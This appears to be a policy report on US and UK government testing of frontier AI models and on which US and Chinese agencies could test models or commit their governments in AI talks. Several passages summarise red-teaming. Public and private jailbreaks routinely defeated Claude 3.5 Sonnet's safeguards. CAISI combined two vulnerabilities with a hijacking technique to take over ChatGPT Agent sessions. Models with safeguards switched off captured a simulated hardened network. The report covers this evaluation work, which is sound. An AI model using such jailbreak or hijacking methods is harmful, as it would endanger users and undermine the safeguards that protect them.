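They had a limited period of access. Staff first ran trial versions of their tests and read through the results, looking for technical faults that might make the model seem less able than it was. They fixed the faults, ran the full tests and gave Anthropic their first findings before the release. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two teams helped each other improve their methods and interpret the results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the findings, with the score of the best comparison model in brackets here:

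| Area | American tests | British tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Questions on practical research: well below human experts in most cases, but sometimes above them when the model had software tools | Not published |
| Hacking | 40 public challenges: 32.5% solved (35%) | 47 challenges, 32 of them private: 36% solved at "apprentice" level (29%) |
| Software and AI development | Improving other AI models: 57% of the best human improvement (48%) | Private tasks: 66% solved in software engineering (64%), 47% in general reasoning (35%) |
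| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks worked routinely |

A jailbreak is an input that tricks a model into answering a request it should refuse. The finding on jailbreaks is the most convincing of the four, because two teams reached it with partly different methods. The hacking scores are less clear, because the new model did slightly worse than its best competitor in the American test but better in the British one. NIST also warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error.

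The institutes did not decide whether Anthropic should release the model. They published their technical report four weeks after the release, and in it they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings, so Anthropic may have seen results that the public has not.

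The institutes next tested OpenAI's o1 model in three of the four areas, leaving out safeguards. The American team brought in hacking experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal agency that protects civilian networks to read records of what the model had done. Given ten attempts at each of the 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best of the other models. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the tests but leaves out the results.

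The o1 report also gives reason not to rely on exact scores. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported a 46 per cent success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on apprentice-level hacking tasks, which correspond to one to three years of professional experience. A month earlier, UK AISI had reported 36 per cent for the same model. Changes in the tasks, the number of attempts or the software around the model could explain the difference. The o1 report gives o1's score at this level as 46 per cent in one place and 36 per cent in another. There are only 13 tasks at this level, so one extra success adds almost eight percentage points.

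If two governments had agreed that any model scoring above 40 per cent needed extra safeguards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been below the threshold in November and above it in December. The technical teams of close allies could settle that with a phone call, but rival governments would probably each suspect the other of choosing the score that suited it.

### New names, new mandates

Britain renamed its institute on 14 February 2025, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, and the Trump administration renamed the American one that June. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. The subjects they test changed less than the names did, because hacking, biological weapons and jailbreaks are also considered security problems.

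The larger change was in whom the American institute served. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's task as working with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks. An institute with that mandate can still work with foreign partners, but it has to show that American companies benefit.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, that year, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two vulnerabilities that it at first thought attackers could not use. It then combined them with a technique that hijacks the AI itself, and took over the agent's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

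The British institute instead tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for misuse. The testers looked for jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI says that the British institute considered the safeguards much stronger by the end.

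It is less clear how far this was joint work. OpenAI describes two separate projects, while NIST credits a partnership with the British institute, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers to "successful collaboration with CAISI". In 2024 both institutes tested the same model in the same areas and published scores. In 2025 each worked on a separate problem, and the public learned about the results mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI argues that continuing work is more valuable than one-off tests before a release. That is probably true for finding and fixing faults, but a company also benefits from fixing its product before anyone publishes a score.

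*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The US government had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's policy and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where a foreign partner needs more than technical skill to take part.

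### Ten members and ten languages

The two institutes also helped to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government was still using it to share testing practice in May 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

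For the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers all examined Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

In a later exercise led by Singapore's institute, participants tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated thousands of prompts designed to get the models to help with crimes, reveal private information or reproduce copyrighted work, and they also tried jailbreaks. An AI grader and human reviewers judged the answers.

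The safeguards worked better in some languages, and against some kinds of harm, than others. The AI grader's reliability also varied, so a test that relied on it alone could misjudge a model in some languages. The testers also concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to local circumstances. A request for someone's American social security number, for example, tests very little in a country without such numbers.

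China was not a founding member, and no Chinese institute took part in the language exercise, although Mandarin was one of the languages. This is a pity, because exercises on public models are much easier to share with a rival than the tests of Claude and o1. The language results also matter for any agreement with China, because American testers working in English and Chinese testers working in Mandarin could get different results from the same model without either side making a mistake.

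### Washington withdraws access, then restores it

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It depends on companies' goodwill, which proved insufficient in September 2026.

That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, not from CAISI. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That aim is reasonable, because a model that can find security flaws in American networks is dangerous in anyone's hands, but the request made British access depend on how quickly the US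 government finished its tests.

The practical effect of the White House request to withhold models from AISI is harder to establish. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company offered only to certain American organisations, but had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The British government insisted that the two countries were still working closely together.

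Washington reversed the decision within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. He also credited a summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. AISI was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models. But Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

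AISI's results in December showed why Britain was so keen to get access. Its testers had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

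The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. Even so, AISI had expected the test to last for months. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI confirmed AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model.

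The prime minister received the findings before AISI published them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, told organisations to reassess their risks. The test led a government office to act differently, which the US-China talks have not yet done.

### Matched institutions or old allies?

The United States and Britain had shared intelligence for decades before 2023, but they began joint tests of AI models only after both had built institutes to run them. Australia, another close ally, signed an agreement with Britain's AISI in May 2026, once it had an institute of its own. Even close allies therefore need a technical body on each side for this kind of cooperation.

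Having counterpart institutes also improves the technical work. AISI had made its testing software, Inspect, publicly available, and the American team rebuilt its set of hacking challenges to run on it. Diplomats would have been unlikely to propose this, and it needed no minister's approval. The cooperation also survived changes of government in both countries, the renaming of both institutes and a new mandate for the American one. This supports Asia Society's argument that technical staff provide continuity in a diplomatic channel, though the two countries also had many other reasons to stay on good terms.

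The alliance matters most for the access it gives the institutes to companies' models. OpenAI describes its partners as "allied governments", and it is hard to imagine the company giving a Chinese institute a model with its protections removed, however skilled the testers. Intelligence ties also help governments share results. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to pass sensitive reports on AI through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. China has no such arrangement with any of the five countries.

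Both institutes also deal with many of the same companies. Microsoft, for instance, describes its partnerships with both in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The two teams can therefore discuss the same systems, and a company has an incentive to cooperate when both governments could cause it problems. American and Chinese testers, by contrast, would each have their best access to companies that the other side distrusts.

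The dispute in September comes closest to separating these explanations. AISI's staff, tests and American counterpart were the same as the month before, but a request from a different White House office put its access in doubt, and ministers had to win it back. The institutes' joint work is useful because of their skills, but they need political permission to do it on unreleased models.

A US-China version would therefore have to start with public models, as the memorandum of 2024 did. The two sides could begin without sharing private tests. The 40 hacking challenges that the American institute gave to Claude and o1 come from Cybench, a public collection by researchers at Stanford University. A Chinese team and an American team could each run them on the same downloadable model and compare scores. If the scores differed, the two teams would have a technical question to answer at their next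 meeting.

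## American and Chinese agencies: who can test a model and who can commit the government

The American and British institutes could test models together because each was the other's obvious partner. An American official who wants to compare test results with China has to choose among about ten Chinese bodies, and a Chinese official has much the same problem in Washington.

A government needs people to do five jobs if it is to keep an agreement on AI risk. Technical evaluation means testing the models, and national-security review means judging whether the results threaten the country. Industrial policy comes in because somebody has to weigh what the agreement would cost domestic companies. Diplomats conduct the talks. Political authorisation comes from leaders who can approve the outcome and make other agencies comply. Asia Society, which sorted both governments' agencies by these functions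 in June 2026, found none that combined all five. By early December the main bodies were these:

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | CAISI, in the Commerce Department; the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and laboratories; the National Security Agency (NSA), for hacking | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes; the internet regulator, for mandatory tests |
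| National-security review | The NSA and other intelligence agencies; the civilian cyber agency (CISA); the Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministry of State Security; Ministry of Public Security; the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department; White House science office | Planning commission; industry ministry; science ministry |
| Diplomacy | Treasury; State Department | Foreign ministry; commerce ministry, on trade |
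| Political authorisation | The president and the White House chief of staff, with the Super Intelligence Force coordinating | Xi and the party's top leadership, with party commissions coordinating |

A government has an expertise-authority gap if the bodies that can test AI models cannot make binding decisions. Authority here covers two powers, making a company do something, such as delay a release, and promising a foreign government that the company will do it. An agency could have either power without the other, but a government needs both to make and keep such a promise.

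Presidents don't test models themselves, so some separation between testing models and committing the government is normal. It does little harm if test results reach someone who acts on them. AISI's results did in London in December, although AISI has no legal powers either.

### CAISI can test models but not stop them

CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, according to Asia Society. Its scientists examine unreleased models under agreements with five developers. They also study whether hostile groups could use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*, 2026). They can recommend changes to a company, but they cannot order changes, license a model or delay its release. Since the agreements are voluntary, a company that disliked the results could presumably stop providing models.

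The centre is also small. Congress gave it $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years, about an eighth of what Britain spends on AISI. A bill to establish CAISI in law would double that, but its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million a year. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in July that it could use more money because people who can test models can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

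CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026, so a Chinese institute that wrote to its director in April could have been dealing with a third person by August. The White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had realised he used to work there. His replacement, the former Energy Department official Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, then became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

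In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluation reports while agencies carried out a new executive order. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a request for CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which carried the same story.

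Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please AI companies. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The centre would be more useful in talks with China if the White House listened to it, but that closeness would give Chinese officials another reason to doubt its results.

On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although for now the two terms mean the same thing in law, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). CAISI has been renamed again and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, though The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*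 (2026) reports that its programmes will continue as before.

### The power to restrict exports

The government has one way to take a model off the market, the export order, but CAISI does not control it. An order of 12 June 2026 barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from the public altogether, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, probably because it could not easily check every user's nationality. By mid-July the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

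Accounts differ on the motive for the order. Asia Society attributes it to fears that foreign adversaries would get around the model's safeguards. Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, links it to a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. Neither gives a CAISI test as the reason.

The Commerce Department has both the government's best testers and its strongest legal tool for restricting a model, but the two have no settled connection. The tool is also badly suited to safety, because it lets the government keep a dangerous model away from foreigners but gives it no direct power to stop an American from using one.

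### What the June order changed

Trump signed the new executive order on 2 June 2026. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of examining frontier models, with 60 days to set up two things:

- A classified set of tests for how well models can hack. The agencies must also choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models have reached it.
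- A voluntary scheme in which developers can ask whether a model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The government also helps choose the partners, who get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

CAISI has a modest role in the scheme because the three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but do not need its consent. Commerce was a late addition to the consultation, according to the lobbying firm BGR's comparison of drafts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and a draft from May had left it out. That draft would also have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14.

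Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (2026) is addressed to fifteen officials, including the secretaries of state, energy and the Treasury, but not the secretary of commerce.

For hacking, the order narrows the gap between expertise and authority, since the NSA has technical skill and now decides which models count as dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. However accurate its assessments, the NSA cannot stop a release under this order. It can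 label a model, but the company then decides whether to take part in the scheme.

The NSA would also be an awkward partner for China. Its director commands the US military's cyber forces, and the agency breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Chinese hackers have targeted American infrastructure. Asia Society doubts that the NSA belongs in the first stages of a dialogue, so the agency with the clearest role in judging models may not take part.

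The Energy Department works on nuclear risks, which may be easier to discuss with China. Before the Geneva meeting, it began classified tests of whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. In June 2026, according to Asia Society, its nuclear security agency and laboratories were still the only parts of the government that did such testing regularly. They also worked with Anthropic on software that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers can learn the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have such weapons, so Asia Society thinks nuclear, chemical and biological risks may make the best early agenda. But the June order covers only hacking and does not name the Energy Department.

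### Who speaks for Washington

Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI talks with China mainly because they grew out of the trade negotiations he was already running. He has the president's confidence, which matters more than his department's experience. The Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a say.

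The State Department's bureau for arms control and strategic stability would be well suited to handle talks on military AI. It is less suited to an agreement on testing commercial models, because much of the argument would be about business. Asia Society also names Kratsios and Jacob Helberg, a State Department under-secretary, as possible participants, but neither appears to have worked much on governing frontier models.

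On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials meant to coordinate the government's AI policy. His statement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), names four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent.

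A group this senior could settle the kind of dispute that leaves an American delegation with nothing to offer. Bessent's membership also connects it to the talks with China. But none of the people named is from Commerce, Energy or State, so the main civilian testers would need someone else to represent them. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the force will contact, which include consumers, religious organisations and AI companies but not foreign governments.

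Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator with some background in cybersecurity, not an AI researcher (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*, 2026). By late November Trump had also made him acting cyber director, according to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* by Volz, Pager and Barnes. Clayton therefore oversees the intelligence agencies, the new force and the office that asked companies in September to withhold models from Britain. This concentrates a lot of authority among officials who are used to secrecy, which may make it harder for testers to share anything with China.

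The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and recommend what the federal government's role should be. Until then, an American negotiator cannot know whether Washington will keep relying on voluntary testing, and would be unwise to promise China more than that.

### The Chinese regulator has the power

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can keep a model from the public through mandatory registration and testing, while CAISI has no comparable power.

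The regulator answers to a party commission that includes Cai Qi, who is Xi's chief of staff and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. Asia Society expects any warning about AI from the regulator to reach the leadership quickly.

But much of the regulator's job is controlling information. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department, and Sheehan found that its tests had mostly screened for unwelcome political content. Officials who can spot a forbidden reference to history may not be able to tell whether a model's advice on growing bacteria is dangerous.

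Other ministries have power over parts of the subject:

- The industry ministry sets technical standards and shapes the companies' commercial environment.
- The planning commission (the National Development and Reform Commission) directs investment in data centres and chips. It has been gaining influence over AI but does not specialise in the safety of models.
- The science ministry funds research, and has sometimes sent a vice minister to international meetings on AI safety.
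- The Ministry of Public Security deals with cybercrime and enforces companies' network security, while the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence.
- The military has its own technology commission, with local teams that look for useful commercial inventions in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an.

These bodies also answer to different leaders. Among the vice premiers, Ding Xuexiang oversees science and economic planning, Zhang Guoqing oversees industry, and He Lifeng runs trade negotiations with the United States, which makes him Bessent's obvious counterpart. Asia Society argues that Xi has deliberately balanced these portfolios instead of putting one person in charge of AI.

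This could cause trouble even if Bessent and He got on well. Suppose they agreed that both countries would test new models for biological risks. Neither He nor the foreign ministry could instruct the internet regulator to do it, because the regulator reports through the party system in which Cai works. Somebody would have to persuade Cai or Xi, and the people best placed to do so may never have met an American negotiator.

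### The Chinese testers have the skill

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions. Its founders unveiled it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's answer to foreign safety institutes. Unlike CAISI, it does not test models itself. It is also not a government agency, so it cannot make decisions on the government's behalf.

Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two state-linked research bodies, CAICT and CCID. Several can test models, as the Shanghai laboratory did in 2025. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Asia Society does not list as a member, also works on testing. Its head, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has advised the United Nations, and Asia Society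 suggests watching for his inclusion in a Chinese delegation.

The Chinese testers probably have less access than CAISI to the companies and to secret information. CnAISDA seems to be on good terms with China's AI developers, but Asia Society found no sign that its experts work as closely inside the companies as CAISI's do. The Chinese testers also don't seem to have built comparable links with specialists in biological weapons, or with the police units that could give them a secure place to test.

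China has had an official list of AI dangers to work from since September 2025, when TC260, the national standards committee, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the regulator's guidance. The framework covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for hacking and for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it introduces a way to grade risks by severity. TC260 had dropped chemical and biological weapons from an earlier draft standard, so including them in the framework makes talks on these weapons easier to justify in Beijing.

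The framework gives the two countries' testers something to compare, but China has still not given any body clear authority to judge whether a frontier model poses these risks. The Chinese regulator can block a model but cannot determine that it is dangerous, and the laboratories that can determine this have no power to act on it. In the United States, the testers are easier to identify, but no regulator has equivalent power to block a model.

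American and Chinese testers hardly know each other. According to Asia Society, American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings both attended.

### Comparing tests for biological misuse

Suppose the two governments agree to compare how they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Each tests the same downloadable model, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous work. They then exchange methods and scores. They need no company's permission, so this is about as easy as a joint task on biology could be.

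In Washington, Bessent could accept the proposal, but he would need the Commerce Department to provide CAISI's staff, and the intelligence agencies would probably want to check that the test questions gave nothing away. The June order would not help settle who decides, because it does not cover biology. If the agencies disagreed, the Super Intelligence Force or the chief of staff would have to choose. In Beijing, the foreign ministry could receive the proposal but would have to win over the internet regulator. The Ministry of State Security would obviously also care what China told the Americans about biological risks. If these agencies disagreed, someone near the top of the party would have to decide.

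CAISI would be the natural choice to run the American test, since it tested Claude's knowledge of biology in 2024. China would have several options. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has relevant experience. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has skilled people, but in March 2025 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts what American organisations can supply to it, so CAISI would need legal advice before sending it any software. China could also give the job to technical staff who work for the regulator, but this might change what the test measured.

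For example, CAISI might report that novices using the model completed 30 of 100 practice tasks, while those with only the internet completed 20. The Chinese regulator's staff, who are used to checking content, might report that the model refused 96 of 100 dangerous questions. Both could be correct, since the American result suggests that the model gives real help and the Chinese result shows that it usually refuses when asked directly. Neither team could tell from the other's number whether they disagreed about the model. To find out, they would need another meeting to run each other's tests, and they would have to get approval again.

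Sharing even these numbers could be difficult. CAISI would be sending Beijing the kind of report it has stopped publishing at home. The Shanghai laboratory has published work on extreme risks, but publishing research is different from giving a foreign government an official assessment. CnAISDA could pass the laboratory's findings to the Americans but could not vouch for them on the state's behalf.

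Suppose both teams agree the model is dangerous. People have already downloaded it, so neither government can recall it, but they could try to prevent the next one. CAISI could warn American developers. Six companies promised in September to adopt controls on biological and other threats and to accept outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The promise is voluntary, and by November the administration had not said how it would check compliance. The American response would therefore depend on each company's judgement.

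The Chinese regulator could refuse to register a similar model or demand changes first. But it would have to be willing to treat a biological test as seriously as a political one, and the laboratory could not force it to. A ban would also work best on services offered to the public in China, and might do less about a model that people abroad had already copied.

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts from the relevant agencies. The testers could then clear up confusion over scores during the meeting. This would help less with acting on the results, because the American government lacks the necessary power, whoever it sends.

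### The access problem

Testing a downloadable model avoids the hardest question of whether one country's testers can examine the other's best closed models. Chinese researchers are right that serious evaluation requires access, though how much depends on the test. A tester can learn something by typing questions as an ordinary customer, but may need a version with its safeguards removed to measure the most help a model could give a weapon-maker. Some experiments also need the model's weights, and anyone who has those can copy the model.

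Anthropic has already had such a request, from a Chinese think tank that wanted access to Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in software. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Anthropic was sharing the model with selected organisations so that they could fix their systems. The scheme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but no Chinese institution was part of it from the start. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves against hackers, but they would still keep the subject out of the talks because it has become what the analyst Paul Triolo calls "politically radioactive".

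American suspicion has a practical basis. In July 2026 the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies over allegations that they had distilled American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. A safety tester might send a model 10,000 questions and save every reply, and so would a company distilling it. They differ in how they use the replies, but somebody else could still train a model on an honest tester's collection.

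The situation looks unfair from Beijing. Nearly all of China's models are open source, so CAISI can download and test them without permission, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models. In Asia Society's view, some of CAISI's assessments of Chinese companies have also been political, which makes it a less welcome partner. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange methods for testing models and finding their weaknesses. But according to AI Safety in China, she wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into an assessment system that the United States alone had designed.

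Military contracts make the problem worse. The Pentagon agreed in May 2026 to use eight leading AI companies' products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Asia Society warns that such cooperation reinforces a Chinese belief that American AI companies are becoming part of the national-security state. Using an American model to help run military systems gives China more reason to want to know how the model behaves, but also gives the United States more reason to deny anyone from China access to it.

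The two sides could exchange testing methods without giving each other access to their models. Each would test its own companies' models and report the results to the other. This is the most realistic arrangement, but each government would have to trust results it cannot check.

Chinese testers could also write a test and let CAISI run it on a closed American model. CAISI would send Beijing only the score, so nobody in China would have access to the model or see its answers. China would have to trust CAISI to run the test properly, and the Americans would learn from the questions what worried Chinese experts. The White House would have to accept that the score might reveal how capable the model was. The company would also have to agree, because CAISI cannot compel it to take part.

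## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026

In 2026 the United States and China restarted their official AI talks and assigned them to trade negotiators, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for Washington and Vice Premier He Lifeng for Beijing. Neither man runs the institutes that test AI models. By early December the two sides had held one session on AI that both governments confirmed, in New York on 20 September.

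### An uneven announcement in May

Trump visited Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had published a fact sheet on the summit on 17 May but, according to Geopolitechs, had not formally announced the dialogue when Guo spoke.

American confirmation came in television interviews, and Trump's was half-hearted. He told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was hard to put them on "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. He also ranked the planned AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on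 trade and investment.

China had formally announced a dialogue, but the only description of its contents came from the United States, which had made no formal announcement. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, came closest to setting out a Chinese agenda when he said before the summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". AI Safety in China took this as a sign that Beijing might discuss a wider range of safety issues than Bessent had mentioned.

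Chinese scholars were more specific. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested joint exercises for AI crises and technical exchanges on testing. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and to work out detailed rules under it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed a short list of dangers that included cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and loss of control, and insisted that developing countries have a say. None of this was official policy, but a Chinese negotiator could have quickly put together an agenda from these proposals. Four months later, Xiao was still criticising Beijing for not having published an agenda.

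Bessent had forecast talks within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest. They took place eighteen weeks after the summit, when the trade delegations met to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. The AI talks may simply have had to wait for the next round of trade talks.

### Eight hours in New York

He and Bessent met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* reports that the talks lasted about eight hours and the two men also spoke alone. The other participants named in reports were the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and Li Chenggang, whom Beijing had just promoted to a senior trade post. AI specialists may have attended, but neither government named any.

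The delegations also had to discuss tariffs, rare earth supplies and a possible extension of their trade truce. The official Chinese summary, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI only in its last sentence, without details.

Bessent told reporters he had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents. The next day he said he also wanted protocols for rogue AI agents and for non-state actors, including those active in cyberspace. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he expected senior officials to discuss AI again in Shenzhen in about two months. He blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face hack and said AI laboratories were free to slow their work at any time.

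On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying the round's other subjects included tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the truce. The foreign ministry had led the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024 and announced the new dialogue in May, but by September the commerce ministry was reporting on it. The foreign ministry may have lost responsibility for AI, or the commerce ministry may just have been reporting on its own meeting. Either way, American officials with questions about AI now had a different ministry to contact.

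### Why AI went into the trade talks

The best argument for the arrangement is its speed in September. On a Sunday, Bessent proposed a channel for incidents, and by the following Saturday both governments had announced one. The chairs of the Geneva talks had to report to Sullivan and Wang Yi, who then had to take any proposal to the presidents. Bessent and He are senior enough to skip most of those steps, and they were meeting days before a summit that had to produce results.

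Trade negotiators also have to keep meeting, because their truce has an expiry date and tariffs will rise unless they negotiate an extension. He, Bessent and Greer held a video call in December 2025, according to People's Daily's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025), and He and Bessent held another in July 2026. AI talks benefit from this schedule and don't need their own. The Geneva dialogue had no comparable deadline, so officials could let it lapse without consequence.

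The arrangement limits the expertise in the talks. Trade officials can agree that their countries should exchange testing methods, but they need other agencies to do it, and the Treasury has few staff to organise them. Bessent could fix this by bringing CAISI's scientists, and He by bringing people from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

It is harder to keep other agenda items from displacing AI. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, says farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. "Both sides may want to pick something relatively easy to start", he says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He is right that early results could build trust, but negotiators who can report a soybean sale also have less need to report anything on AI.

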